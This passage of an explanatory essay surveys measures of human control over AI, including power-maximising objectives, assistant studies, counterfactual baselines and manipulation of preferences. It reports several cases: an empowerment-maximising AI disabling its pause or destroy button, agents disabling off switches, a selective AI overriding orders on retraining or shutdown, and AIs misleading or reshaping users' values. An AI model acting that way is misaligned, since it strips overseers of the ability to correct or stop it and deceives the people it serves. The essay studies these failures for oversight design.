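where I is each person's individual power, calculated much like W. The sum is over people, and the number ξ (xi) sets how much the AI dislikes inequality.

Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, enough for one yes-or-no choice. Then P = −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. If one of them loses that choice, the sum is more than 1 and P falls below 0, however powerful the other becomes.

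This protection is weaker in a larger group. With three people, taking away one person's last bit is worthwhile if each of the other two goes from 1 bit to more than 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that the AI won't take a person's last bit to benefit k others who start with 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting that bit therefore requires a ξ of about 10 when 1,000 others could gain, and about 33 when everyone else on Earth could. At such values the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

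The long-term score combines P at different times in a similar way:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ]

Here P(u) is the total power u steps from now, and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later times. η sets the penalty for unevenness over time, and ρ sets the penalty for uncertainty. If we set η and ρ to 1 and ignore γ, two periods with a P of 1 score −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0. A period with a P of 0 followed by one with a P of 2 scores −log₂(1 + 1/4) ≈ −0.32. The AI therefore chooses the steady arrangement, although the total of P is the same in both.

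The AI chooses actions with some randomness, picking higher-scoring ones more often. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive whatever it misses to an extreme. Harms's formula shows why this might worry them. Randomness reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### An AI that empowers people may refuse to be paused

Heitzig and Potham predict several behaviours that would be welcome. For example, their AI would limit the number of options it offers a person to about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. Beyond that point, the person would lose more from extra mistakes than they would gain from extra choices. An AI that maximised channel capacity would instead offer as many options as it could.

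The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order, or the wrong answer to a request for confirmation, one time in ten, and a goal loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. If the AI acts on the first order, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks once for confirmation, and starts again when the answers conflict, the chance rises to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly. The AI would also label its buttons and keep its promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do.

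An AI told to maximize human control may still prevent people from stopping it. The 2026 paper considers an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working button gives people more options, but they lose the AI's help temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it. For most settings of the model, the AI disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use either button too often, or its help is worth too much to them.

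A simple average is enough to show how this happens, although the real formula is more complicated. Suppose someone has 10 bits of power with the AI's help and 4 bits without it, and a working pause button adds 1 bit. If they would pause the AI 10% of the time, the button leaves them with 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 1 = 10.4 bits on average. This is more than the 10 bits they would have with the button disabled, so the AI keeps it working. If they would pause the AI half the time, they would average only 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 bits, so the AI disables the button.

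People can pause the AI as long as they rarely want to. If they want to often enough, the AI blocks them, and by the but-for test they have no control over whether it runs. The higher the AI's estimate of its own usefulness, the less often people have to want to pause it before it blocks them.

Heitzig and Potham discuss other side effects. The AI might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can fully understand. It might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help them cooperate better. It might also leave people with the means to harm themselves if it predicts that they are unlikely to use them. To discourage deception, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other and what is true. To make people less dependent on the AI, designers could have it assume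 a small chance that it will start acting randomly, or even against the people it is meant to help.

They also argue that it isn't clear whether the side effects are undesirable, since the AI causes them only when they increase people's total power. But this argument holds only if both the measure and the AI's model of the world are right. People most need a pause button when one of these is wrong, and in that case the AI may be sure that pausing it would be a mistake. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for failures in the whole approach. Their 2026 paper also mentions using long-term power as a limit on what an AI may do while it pursues another goal, though some versions of the limit might be impossible to satisfy.

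### Training assistants to empower their users

Most experiments have used simpler goals based on information, which share a weakness of channel capacity. If an assistant randomly rearranges what each key on a keyboard does, the user's keystrokes still carry the same amount of information about the next state, according to earlier research that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite. An assistant trained only to maximize that amount would have no incentive to keep the keys where the user expects them.

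*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by training a coding assistant on text that people might have written anyway. The method, Empower, takes an unfinished program and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next piece of code is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold and then stop, so it fills in the routine parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer.

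In a double-blind study, 18 people tried the Empower assistant and an untrained version of the same model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use Empower.

| | Empower | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
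| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Ellis and colleagues also ran tests in which a language model played the programmer. On difficult problems, the simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher (nearly three times as high) with the Empower assistant than with an assistant trained in a standard way to copy human code.

These results show that the method produces a less intrusive assistant, but not necessarily one that gives people more control. The method uses the unpredictability of what someone types as an upper limit on their influence over the finished program. But typing mistakes are unpredictable too, so this has the same weakness as the measure under which random overriders had a large share of a decision. The Empower assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may be enough to explain why people liked it. Nobody tested whether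 it was easier to correct or stop.

User approval isn't a reliable sign of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them more positively than average. A model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Ratings may reflect what pleases people in the short term, though some people may simply want to defer to an AI. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants without relying on user approval. In one set of tests, a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and the assistant scores well if it gives real help without revealing the answer.

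An assistant that empowers its user can also disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, measured as how much information the user's actions give about the state three steps later. Other assistants inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows how often each kind of assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, compared with an assistant that acted at random.

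| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice between the two goals made a clear difference only for the more capable assistants. An assistant that had inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander moved near the user, probably because it treated those movements as interference. The empowering assistant did this less, which Yang and colleagues think is because its calculations already included random movement by the bystander. Empowerment was therefore the safer goal here, but it still reduced the bystander's control in more than a quarter of the grids.

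When the assistant's goal also included the bystander's empowerment, that empowerment increased in 52% of the 106 grids where an empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander, and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and say there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

Some of the harm came from the assistant's failure to help. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so would not have helped the user. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

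## Compared with what? Choosing the baseline

Every counterfactual measure compares what happened with a baseline, an alternative that didn't happen. Someone has to choose that baseline, and whether the assistant disempowered the bystander trapped behind the box depends on the choice.

We can get a baseline by changing the person's choice or by changing the AI. If we change only the choice, we learn whether the person controls the outcome. If we instead replace or remove the AI for the same person, we learn whether the AI has given them control or taken it away.

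These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite answers. Suppose a builder with an unbreakable contract was going to finish a project whatever the manager wanted, and an AI that nobody can stop takes over the job. The manager has no control over whether the project is finished, but had none before the AI took over either. Now suppose another manager, who used to choose between ten versions of a project, has an obedient AI that understands only "stop" and "continue". This manager can decide whether the project goes ahead, but has less control than before because they can no longer choose the version.

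### A different choice by the person

The but-for test needs one named alternative, so if there are more than two possible instructions, the result can depend on which one we name. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) includes this in its definition of a cause, in which one event *rather than* another causes one outcome *rather than* another. Suppose an AI obeys "stop" but treats "pause" as "continue". The project continued because the person said "continue" rather than "stop", but not because they said "continue" rather than "pause". Naming one alternative works well if we know what the person was deciding between, but a tester who only tries "stop" won't discover that "pause" has the same effect as "continue".

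Comparing a choice with doing nothing can hide a lack of control, although doing nothing looks like a more neutral baseline. Harms tried this baseline in an early version of his power formula and gave it up for this reason. Suppose Queen Alice's servants wait until she gives an order, then read her favourite food from her face and bring that, whatever she ordered. Pizza is worth 80 to her and no food is worth 0, so giving an order instead of staying silent gains her 80. But she gets pizza even if she orders broccoli. She controls whether she eats but not what she eats, and the comparison with silence doesn't show this.

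Whether doing nothing counts as consent or refusal also depends on the system. An operator who does nothing allows a strike if the weapon proceeds unless cancelled, but prevents it if the weapon needs approval for each strike.

The remaining option is to average over a range of alternatives, as Harms's final formula does. It compares acting on one's own values with acting on values drawn at random, so it needs a probability for each set of values. We could use the probability that the person actually holds those values, but Harms decided against this because an AI could then raise its score by making people's values more random.

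A small case shows how. Suppose an AI always obeys and a person always says what they want, which is for the project to continue with probability p and to stop with probability 1 − p. Getting what they want is worth 1, and the other outcome is worth 0. If they act on their own values, they always get 1. If they act on randomly drawn values, they get 1 only when the drawn values match their own. With the draw based on the person's actual probabilities, their average power is

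1 − [p² + (1 − p)²] = 2p(1 − p)

If people want the project to continue 95% of the time, the score is 0.095. If the AI made their wishes as unpredictable as a coin toss, the score would rise to 0.5, although the project would respond to those wishes exactly as before. For someone who would never want the project stopped, the score is 0, even with a perfectly obedient AI. An AI that always does the opposite of what people say scores −2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they want the project to continue, so it could raise its score by making everyone want the same thing.

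If we fix the draw at fifty-fifty in advance, and use it for the person's own values too, the obedient AI scores 0.5 however predictable the person is. Harms fixed his distribution by giving simpler values more weight, which he called a somewhat arbitrary solution. Fixing the distribution makes the score depend partly on how the AI would treat people with values that nobody holds. That drawback seems acceptable when the measure is an AI's goal. Using the actual distribution is less risky for a tester comparing existing systems, but the tester should still use the same one for every system. Otherwise a system could score higher just because its users were harder to predict.

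Fixing the draw removes one reward for changing people's values, but an AI might still change them for other reasons. Harms therefore added a penalty based on comparing people's values with those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. He saw problems with that baseline. It would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with anyone who might learn from it. And if people would have replaced an idle AI with another one that changed their values, the AI would have a reason to make the same changes itself.

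### The same person without the AI

"Without the AI" can mean several things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied the choice for a related problem, how to stop an AI agent from causing needless damage while it does a task. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for making the world different from a baseline, and compared three baselines:

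- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a certain square. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three ways of measuring change, the agent took the sushi off the belt on its way, because the customer eating it would have irreversibly changed the world from its starting state. They call this interference. It would be a serious fault in a measure of human control, because people use up options by choosing. For example, an AI that had to keep everyone's options as they were on its first day might stop people from selling their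 houses.

In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a change. With five of the eight tested versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An AI with this baseline might similarly give people a new power and later take it away, to restore the situation they would have been in if the AI had done nothing.

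Stepwise inaction avoids both faults because it counts each effect once, when the agent causes it. To catch delayed effects, it also has to predict what each action will lead to. But it doesn't penalize the agent for effects that would also happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If the AI did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling the coffee.

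An AI can exploit this by making its own absence dangerous. In the earlier example, an AI ran a region's electricity network badly, an outcome worth −10, but shutting it down would cause a blackout worth −100. Suppose the region was at 0 when the AI took over, but the old network was wearing out, so the region would now be at −30 if the AI had never taken over.

| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Effect of the AI |
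|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 10 worse |
| AI never switched on | −30 | 20 better |
| AI switched off now | −100 | 90 better |

The second row is the one to use for judging whether installing the AI was a mistake, and the third is for deciding whether to switch it off today. The first row is misleading here because it attributes to the AI wear that would have happened anyway. The AI looks best in the third row, mostly because the region depends on it. A stepwise penalty would have counted the creation of that dependence against the AI at the time, but someone who compares only today's options would miss that the AI created it.

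The choice of baseline can determine whether an agent disables its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable a switch that would otherwise end their task early. With the starting-state baseline, none of them did. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled it if their penalty counted only lost options, but not if it also counted gained options. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and has no options left, so disabling the switch only adds options compared with that baseline. The penalties measured the agent's own options, and a measure based on people's options might have given a different result.

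### Accidents and doomed worlds

Turner's test of non-obstruction compares switching an AI on with never switching it on, and he pointed out two awkward cases. In the first, activating a friendly AI detonates a nuclear bomb through a chain of tiny, unforeseeable effects, so the AI counts as obstructing almost every goal. In the second, an unfriendly AI is about to destroy everyone anyway, so another AI that kills everyone first counts as obstructing nobody. Turner answers that the test concerns an AI's actual impact, whatever its intentions.

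The bomb is the easier case. If nobody could have foreseen the chain of effects, switching the AI on was about as likely to prevent such a disaster as to cause one. The test uses average results, so the accident makes almost no difference if we average over everything people didn't know beforehand.

Averaging doesn't help with the doomed world, because the disaster there is predictable. Like Suzy's throw, the first AI is an actual cause of the outcome, even though a backup would have produced it anyway. Beckers and colleagues treat harm the same way, so a heart attack that kills Batman a millisecond before a cannonball hits him has still harmed him.

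People in the doomed world lack control, whoever caused the deaths. If no instruction they could give would save them, they have no control whether the AI is on or off. It is then true that the AI took no control away, but that is a very poor reason to trust it.

### What people could expect

Some losses of control consist of people never getting control they should have had. A company might sell an AI with no stop button. Its customers have lost no control compared with having no AI. But the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, so if this AI is one, its customers have less control than they should under the law.

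Philosophers know this problem from attempts to define harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm an action does by how much better off the person would have been under a default action, counting only the cases where they would have been better off. For a single known alternative, this is

harm = max(0, value under the default action − actual value)

In their golf clubs example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of clubs that would have been worth 1 to him. Whether this harms him depends on the default, even though what she does and what it causes are the same in both of the following cases. If she owed him nothing, the default is that she keeps the clubs, and the harm is 0. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm is 1.

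Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. An outcome can count as harm only if it leaves the person below that level. In their example, a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip, but not one in a European country where tips are unusual. Neither group of researchers offers a general method for choosing the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can disagree about it. Two people could therefore agree on everything an AI did and still disagree about whether it reduced anyone's control, because they disagree about what its users were entitled to.

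Researchers also disagree about how many alternatives to consider. Beckers and colleagues allow a comparison with any available action. Richens and colleagues object that this counts too many actions as harmful. In their medical example, half of all patients die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived (10% of all patients). But if any alternative is allowed, treatment 1 also counts as harmful, because some patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2.

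Beckers and colleagues object that if we compare actions with a default, the default itself can never count as harmful. A doctor who gives the standard drug to a patient with a rare allergy has surely harmed that patient, even if giving the drug was the default. Richens and colleagues reply that we can choose "no treatment" as the default when that is the comparison we want. This is a good answer, but it works only if we ask the right question.

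A self-driving car case shows what can go wrong when a system's maker lists the alternatives. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its maker assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the software considers only two actions, carrying on and steering into the safety fence. It steers into the fence and injures the driver, Bob. That outcome is worth 0.5 to him, compared with 0 for the collision and 1 for no injury.

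In Beckers and colleagues' terms, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the only alternative on the maker's list was worse. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he's right and we add "alert Bob" to the list, the car had an alternative worth 1 and strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't determine whose list is correct. But the maker's list omits the action that would have given a person control, so anyone measuring human control should check for that kind of omission first.

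### When the AI disagrees

Even with the baseline settled, a person's choice may decide the outcome in some circumstances and not in others. Suppose a log shows that the outcome matched the person's order on 99% of occasions, and that whenever the AI disagreed with the order, the AI got its way. Two quite different systems could have produced this log:

- **The selective AI** usually has no preference and follows whatever order it gets. In one situation in 100 it wants the opposite of what the person orders, and it does what it wants.
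- **The like-minded AI** always does what it wants and ignores orders. In 99 situations out of 100 it happens to want what the person orders.

| | Selective AI | Like-minded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome matches the order | 99% | 99% |
| Outcome would change if the order changed | 99% | 0% |
| Outcome matches the order when the AI disagrees | 0% | 0% |

Changing a person's orders while keeping the situation the same distinguishes the two AIs. The like-minded AI gives people no control. The selective AI gives them control over nearly every decision, but the exceptions may be the decisions that matter most, such as whether to retrain the AI or shut it down. If 99 ordinary decisions are worth 1 each to a person, and the one decision on which the person and the AI disagree is worth 1,000, the person's orders decide only 99 of the 1,099 units of value, or 9%.

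Routine testing could easily miss this. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the selective AI never disagrees in 100 randomly chosen situations. A tester would need 299 such situations for a 95% chance of seeing it disobey at least once, but only one situation if they deliberately created a disagreement.

An average over expected situations also has the fault that led Harms to fix his distribution in advance. The selective AI could raise its score from 99% to 100% by persuading people never to disagree with it. A tester can prevent this by fixing the mix of situations. If half of them are disagreements, both AIs match the order half the time, and an AI that always obeys matches it every time.

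It would be too strict to demand that orders work in every possible circumstance, because no system would pass. Power cuts happen, and people lose their voices. A more useful demand is that orders work whatever the AI wants. If H is the order and W is what the AI wants, we can require that

P(outcome = h | do(H = h), do(W = w)) is high for every order h and every preference w

This condition goes beyond the earlier ones we set for the obedient system. If that system obeys only because it wants to, changing what it wants could make it disobey.

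### Control by permission

Political philosophers have long argued about this kind of dependence. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends a view that goes back to the Roman republic, where a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. On this view, a person is dominated in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, and deceiving the person about it. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker is still dominated, even though nobody interferes, because the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

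Pettit is writing about people and states, but the argument also applies to an AI that could override "stop" and has never been disposed to. Our earlier measures give the same result for this AI as for one that cannot override anyone, because the project responds to every order in both cases. On Pettit's view, the person in the first case does not really have control, because the project responds to them only as long as the AI allows it.

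*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes how demanding this view was in Pettit's earlier work. If a doorkeeper leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will, the people walking through are unfree, however unlikely he is to do it. His goodwill doesn't make them free, and neither do his moral principles, because he could abandon them. Only a check from outside his will can. On this view, training an AI system to want to obey would not be enough. Something else would have to stop it from overriding people, such as a power supply it can't reach.

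The view does allow an AI to refuse an order on terms the person has set. In one of Pettit's examples, retold by Simpson, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to their alcohol cabinet and has the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after being asked. The friend's refusal to hand it over at once is under that person's control. Likewise, if an owner tells an AI to ignore orders sent after midnight, the AI's refusal to follow those orders is under the owner's control.

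Pettit doesn't require absolute protection. People have enough security if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social pressure can sometimes provide this without help from the law. He also holds that someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere doesn't yet have the power to. That may be right about domination, but a tester should be stricter, because an AI that holds an administrator's password without knowing what it opens could find out later.

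Simpson argues that freedom of this kind is impossible. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could together. The slave still does as he likes only with their joint permission, since two of them could change their minds and stop him. The same is true of anyone who lives among other people, including presidents and generals, because a large enough group could always combine against them. Adding protectors doesn't help, since the protectors could combine too. Simpson concludes that freedom depends on other people's virtue after all.

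One reply, which Simpson rejects, is that domination requires a single agent whose decision would be enough for interference to happen. To test for it, we imagine that one agent wants to interfere and hold everyone else's wishes fixed. If the others would refuse to join in, that agent doesn't dominate anyone. This seems reasonable for three masters who make up their own minds, but it's less convincing for AI systems if a company uses copies of one model both to do the work and to monitor it. Whatever changed the worker's preferences, such as a flaw in training, might also change the monitor's, so a tester would have to vary them together.

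Simpson's objection does show that human control always depends on somebody's goodwill, because somebody has to maintain the off switch and be willing to use it. Anyone who claims that control is robust therefore has to specify whose preferences may change and whose must stay the same. For example, a company could claim that "stop" works even if every copy of its model wants the project to continue, as long as at least one of two named operators is willing to cut the power.

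## Which human counts: the current, the informed or the idealized person

The persuader obeys "stop" whatever its goals are, so it passes the robustness test even though it has already influenced which instruction the person gives. An AI can exert this influence in two ways, and the measures discussed so far detect only one.

The persuader breaks the link between what the person wants and what they say, which attainable utility and Harms's measure of power both expose.

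Now suppose an AI changes what the person wants. Without the AI, they would want the project stopped on 50 occasions in 100. The AI persuades them to want it continued on 45 of those, so they now want it continued on 95. They still say what they want nine times in ten, and the AI always obeys. This AI gets the same scores as the obedient system: the person's attainable utility is 0.9 for both goals, the capacity from instruction to project is 1 bit, and Harms's power is 0.4.

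The result changes if we judge it by what the person would have wanted without the AI. The project goes the way they now want on 90 of the 100 occasions, but the way they would have wanted on only 54, because it continues on 41 of the 50 occasions when they would have wanted it stopped.

To say whether an AI left a person in control, we have to decide which version of the person counts. It could be the person as they are now, as they would be if the AI had not acted, as they would be if informed, or as they would be after ideal reflection.

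### Ending up with blue shoes

Turner suggested a simple test for manipulation. Suppose a buyer asks an AI which shoes to get. If they end up with blue shoes whatever they preferred at first, the AI has probably manipulated them. In the notation for interventions, the warning sign is that

P(buys blue | do(first preference = p)) is high for every preference p

The "probably" is needed because the test can give false alarms. If the soles come off all the shoes except the blue ones, an honest adviser will also steer everyone to the blue ones.

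The test also misses some manipulation. An AI could sell every buyer the most expensive pair in their favourite colour. It would pass unless the tester also looked at the price, because the colour depends on the buyer's preference. A chatbot that made all its users ask for the opposite of what they wanted would also pass, because their requests would still depend on their preferences.

The test also misses an AI that moves everyone a little in the same direction. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports such a shift in an experiment with 200 American adults. Participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values each time. For the second dilemma, most first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the same three models. The chatbots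 had instructions to help people reason without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal values, mainly self-enhancement, relative to social values. Their shift relative to the readers was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. But neither their values nor their advice detectably converged, so there was no problem by Turner's test.

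The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without an AI. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none.

People's opinion of the chatbot did not reveal its influence in either study. Participants in the first study who thought well of it were no more likely to shift, and those in the second found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing. A tester therefore needs a comparison group. The first study's comparison group had also read AI text, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to reading and would miss any shift caused by the text itself.

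Researchers know less about long-term use. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that earlier studies of personalised language models covered only short periods. Its own trial followed 992 people for five days, but many people will use one assistant for years.

### The person as they are now

The simplest answer is that the AI should serve whatever the person wants at the moment, but this can reward it for changing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first batch at −100 and, once converted, rates each later batch at 100. After three batches the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he makes them will convert him.

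We could instead have the AI serve what Bob originally wanted. It would leave him alone if he began as a sceptic, but if he began as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

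People also give instructions meant to bind their later selves. Suppose Alice asks her AI to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. If the AI always follows her latest instruction, she can't bind herself, but if it always follows her first, she can never change her mind. As a compromise, Alice could set a delay in advance, so that the AI acts like the friend who returns the key to the alcohol cabinet a day after being asked. This would give both her earlier and her later self some control.

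Harms discussed a harder case with commenters on his proposal, in which a man on Monday wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks the AI should ignore that wish and just follow instructions, even if the man's mistrust is unjustified. An AI that served his wants might decide that the wish outweighs the mistrust and rearrange his neurons anyway.

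One commenter replied that the man both wants and doesn't want the change, so a good AI would ask him to clarify. Harms answered that the AI might be quite sure what the man wants overall, despite his confusion, and then it would have no reason to ask. He added that if a wish counts as much as a command, it's hard to say why the AI shouldn't act on what someone writes in a diary. This is a good reason to start from instructions when we measure control, because people can choose not to give an instruction but can't hide what they want from an AI that reads it in their face.

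### The person as they would have been without the AI

Harms built his penalty for changing people's values into the AI's score by multiplying the gain in power by a similarity term:

score = (power with the AI − power if the AI did nothing) × similarity

The similarity is 1 if the distribution of people's likely values is the same with the AI as it would be if the AI did nothing, and 0 if the two distributions don't overlap. One version is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

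We can apply this to the AI that changes wants. It raises the share of occasions on which the person wants the project continued from 50% to 95%, so

D = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.49

and the similarity is about 0.61. If the person would have no power over the project without the AI, the obedient system scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and this AI scores 0.4 × 0.61 ≈ 0.24. The term finally separates them.

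The score discourages changes in values but doesn't forbid them, because an AI can make up for a change by giving people more power. Suppose an AI could teach people to express themselves perfectly, which would raise their power to 0.5, but the lessons would also move the share who want the project continued to 70%. The similarity would be 0.92 and the score 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46, so the AI would give the lessons.

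The term counts honest teaching as a loss, as in Harms's history of philosophy example. It also penalizes an AI for protecting people. Suppose a propagandist will change someone's values unless the AI intervenes. The baseline is then the person *after* the propaganda, so an AI that blocks it makes their values less similar to the baseline. A commenter pointed this out, and Harms agreed, adding that the AI could not even give people tools to defend themselves.

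He replied by shortening the comparison. Imagine that every minute the AI tosses a quantum coin with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing it for that minute. We then compare the person's values with what they would be if the coin had just frozen the AI, rather than if the AI had never acted. Someone who has asked for a fortress against propaganda would have almost the same values after a one-minute pause, so the AI may build it.

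The shorter comparison fails to detect gradual manipulation. Suppose the AI spreads the change from 50% to 95% evenly over a year. D shrinks with the square of the change, so the minute-by-minute values of D for the year add up to about 0.000001, compared with 0.49 if the AI makes the same change at once. A tester would need to make both comparisons, one over a minute and one over months.

Another commenter suggested that each instruction should allow the AI a limited amount of influence. A request to "teach me about philosophy" would permit no more influence than a typical lesson has. Harms liked the idea but worried about how the AI would use this allowance. A propagandist might pay AIs to instil certain values, and an AI could then use its allowance to promote those values instead of teaching philosophy.

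Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They found that an AI forbidden to have any influence could do nothing useful in most of their examples. An AI that serves the preferences people would have developed anyway has more freedom, but it doesn't try to help them improve on those preferences, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

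An experiment can estimate what people would be like without a service if some of them can do without it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites a trial from before the 2018 American election in which researchers removed people's access to Facebook. They became less politically polarized and reported higher well-being, but they also followed the news less. The trial shows how Facebook changed them, but not which version of them we should listen to, since they were calmer without Facebook but may have known less.

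### The informed person

People often want things because of mistaken beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone wants to drink what is in a glass because they believe it is gin, but it is petrol. A supervisor might say "continue" because a report left out the fact that the project is poisoning a river. The project would then follow the instruction the supervisor gave, but not the one they would have given had they known. The vigilance condition doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that people respond correctly to what they do know.

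"Informed" can mean knowing everything about one's options or knowing as much as one reasonably could. Norlin (1995) draws this distinction in a review of work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, who refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and isn't in emotional distress. The modest version is more useful for measuring control because a tester can bring it about, by telling the supervisor about the river and asking again. The effect of the AI's silence is then

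P(says "stop" | do(told)) − P(says "stop" | do(not told))

If supervisors say "stop" 80% of the time when informed and 30% of the time when uninformed, then half of all decisions depend on what the AI put in its report, even though a person made every one.

This also seems close to how people judge their own decisions. *On the limits of idealized values* observes that we often ask what we would think if we understood a situation better or weren't biased about it.

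Telling people things can change more than what they know. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment only raised considerations, and people's values still changed. The order of the facts and the time an adviser spends on each may matter as much as whether the facts are true. A tester could vary the order and the adviser, and count only the changes of mind that happen every time. If people say "stop" after hearing the facts from one adviser and "continue" after hearing the same facts from another, there may be no single informed version of them to consult.

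### Advice from an ideal self

Philosophers have taken this idea much further. Railton (1986) argues in *Moral Realism* that what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they had complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation and reasoned without error. The ideal self advises the actual self rather than choosing for itself, because the two have different needs. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self would have no wish to, because they already know.

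Michael Smith used a related idea to explain reasons for action. He held that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. This could also settle disagreements between people, if full rationality would make everyone's wants converge. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, reports that Smith thought we could have some confidence in this convergence, but argues that he didn't adequately justify it. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of how we can criticise people's basic desires and tries to base a better one on the nature of agency.

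Sobel had already raised four problems for ideal advisors in 1994:

- **Too many voices.** A person's outlook changes over time, so they have a different ideal self at each age, and these may give conflicting advice.
- **Amnesia.** Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may prejudice us about the next. The advisor would have to live each life, forget it, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view may be quite unlike living it.
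- **Madness.** The whole process might drive the advisor insane.
- **Better off dead.** After experiencing perfection, the advisor might think an ordinary life not worth living, much as we might think about our own life after severe brain damage.

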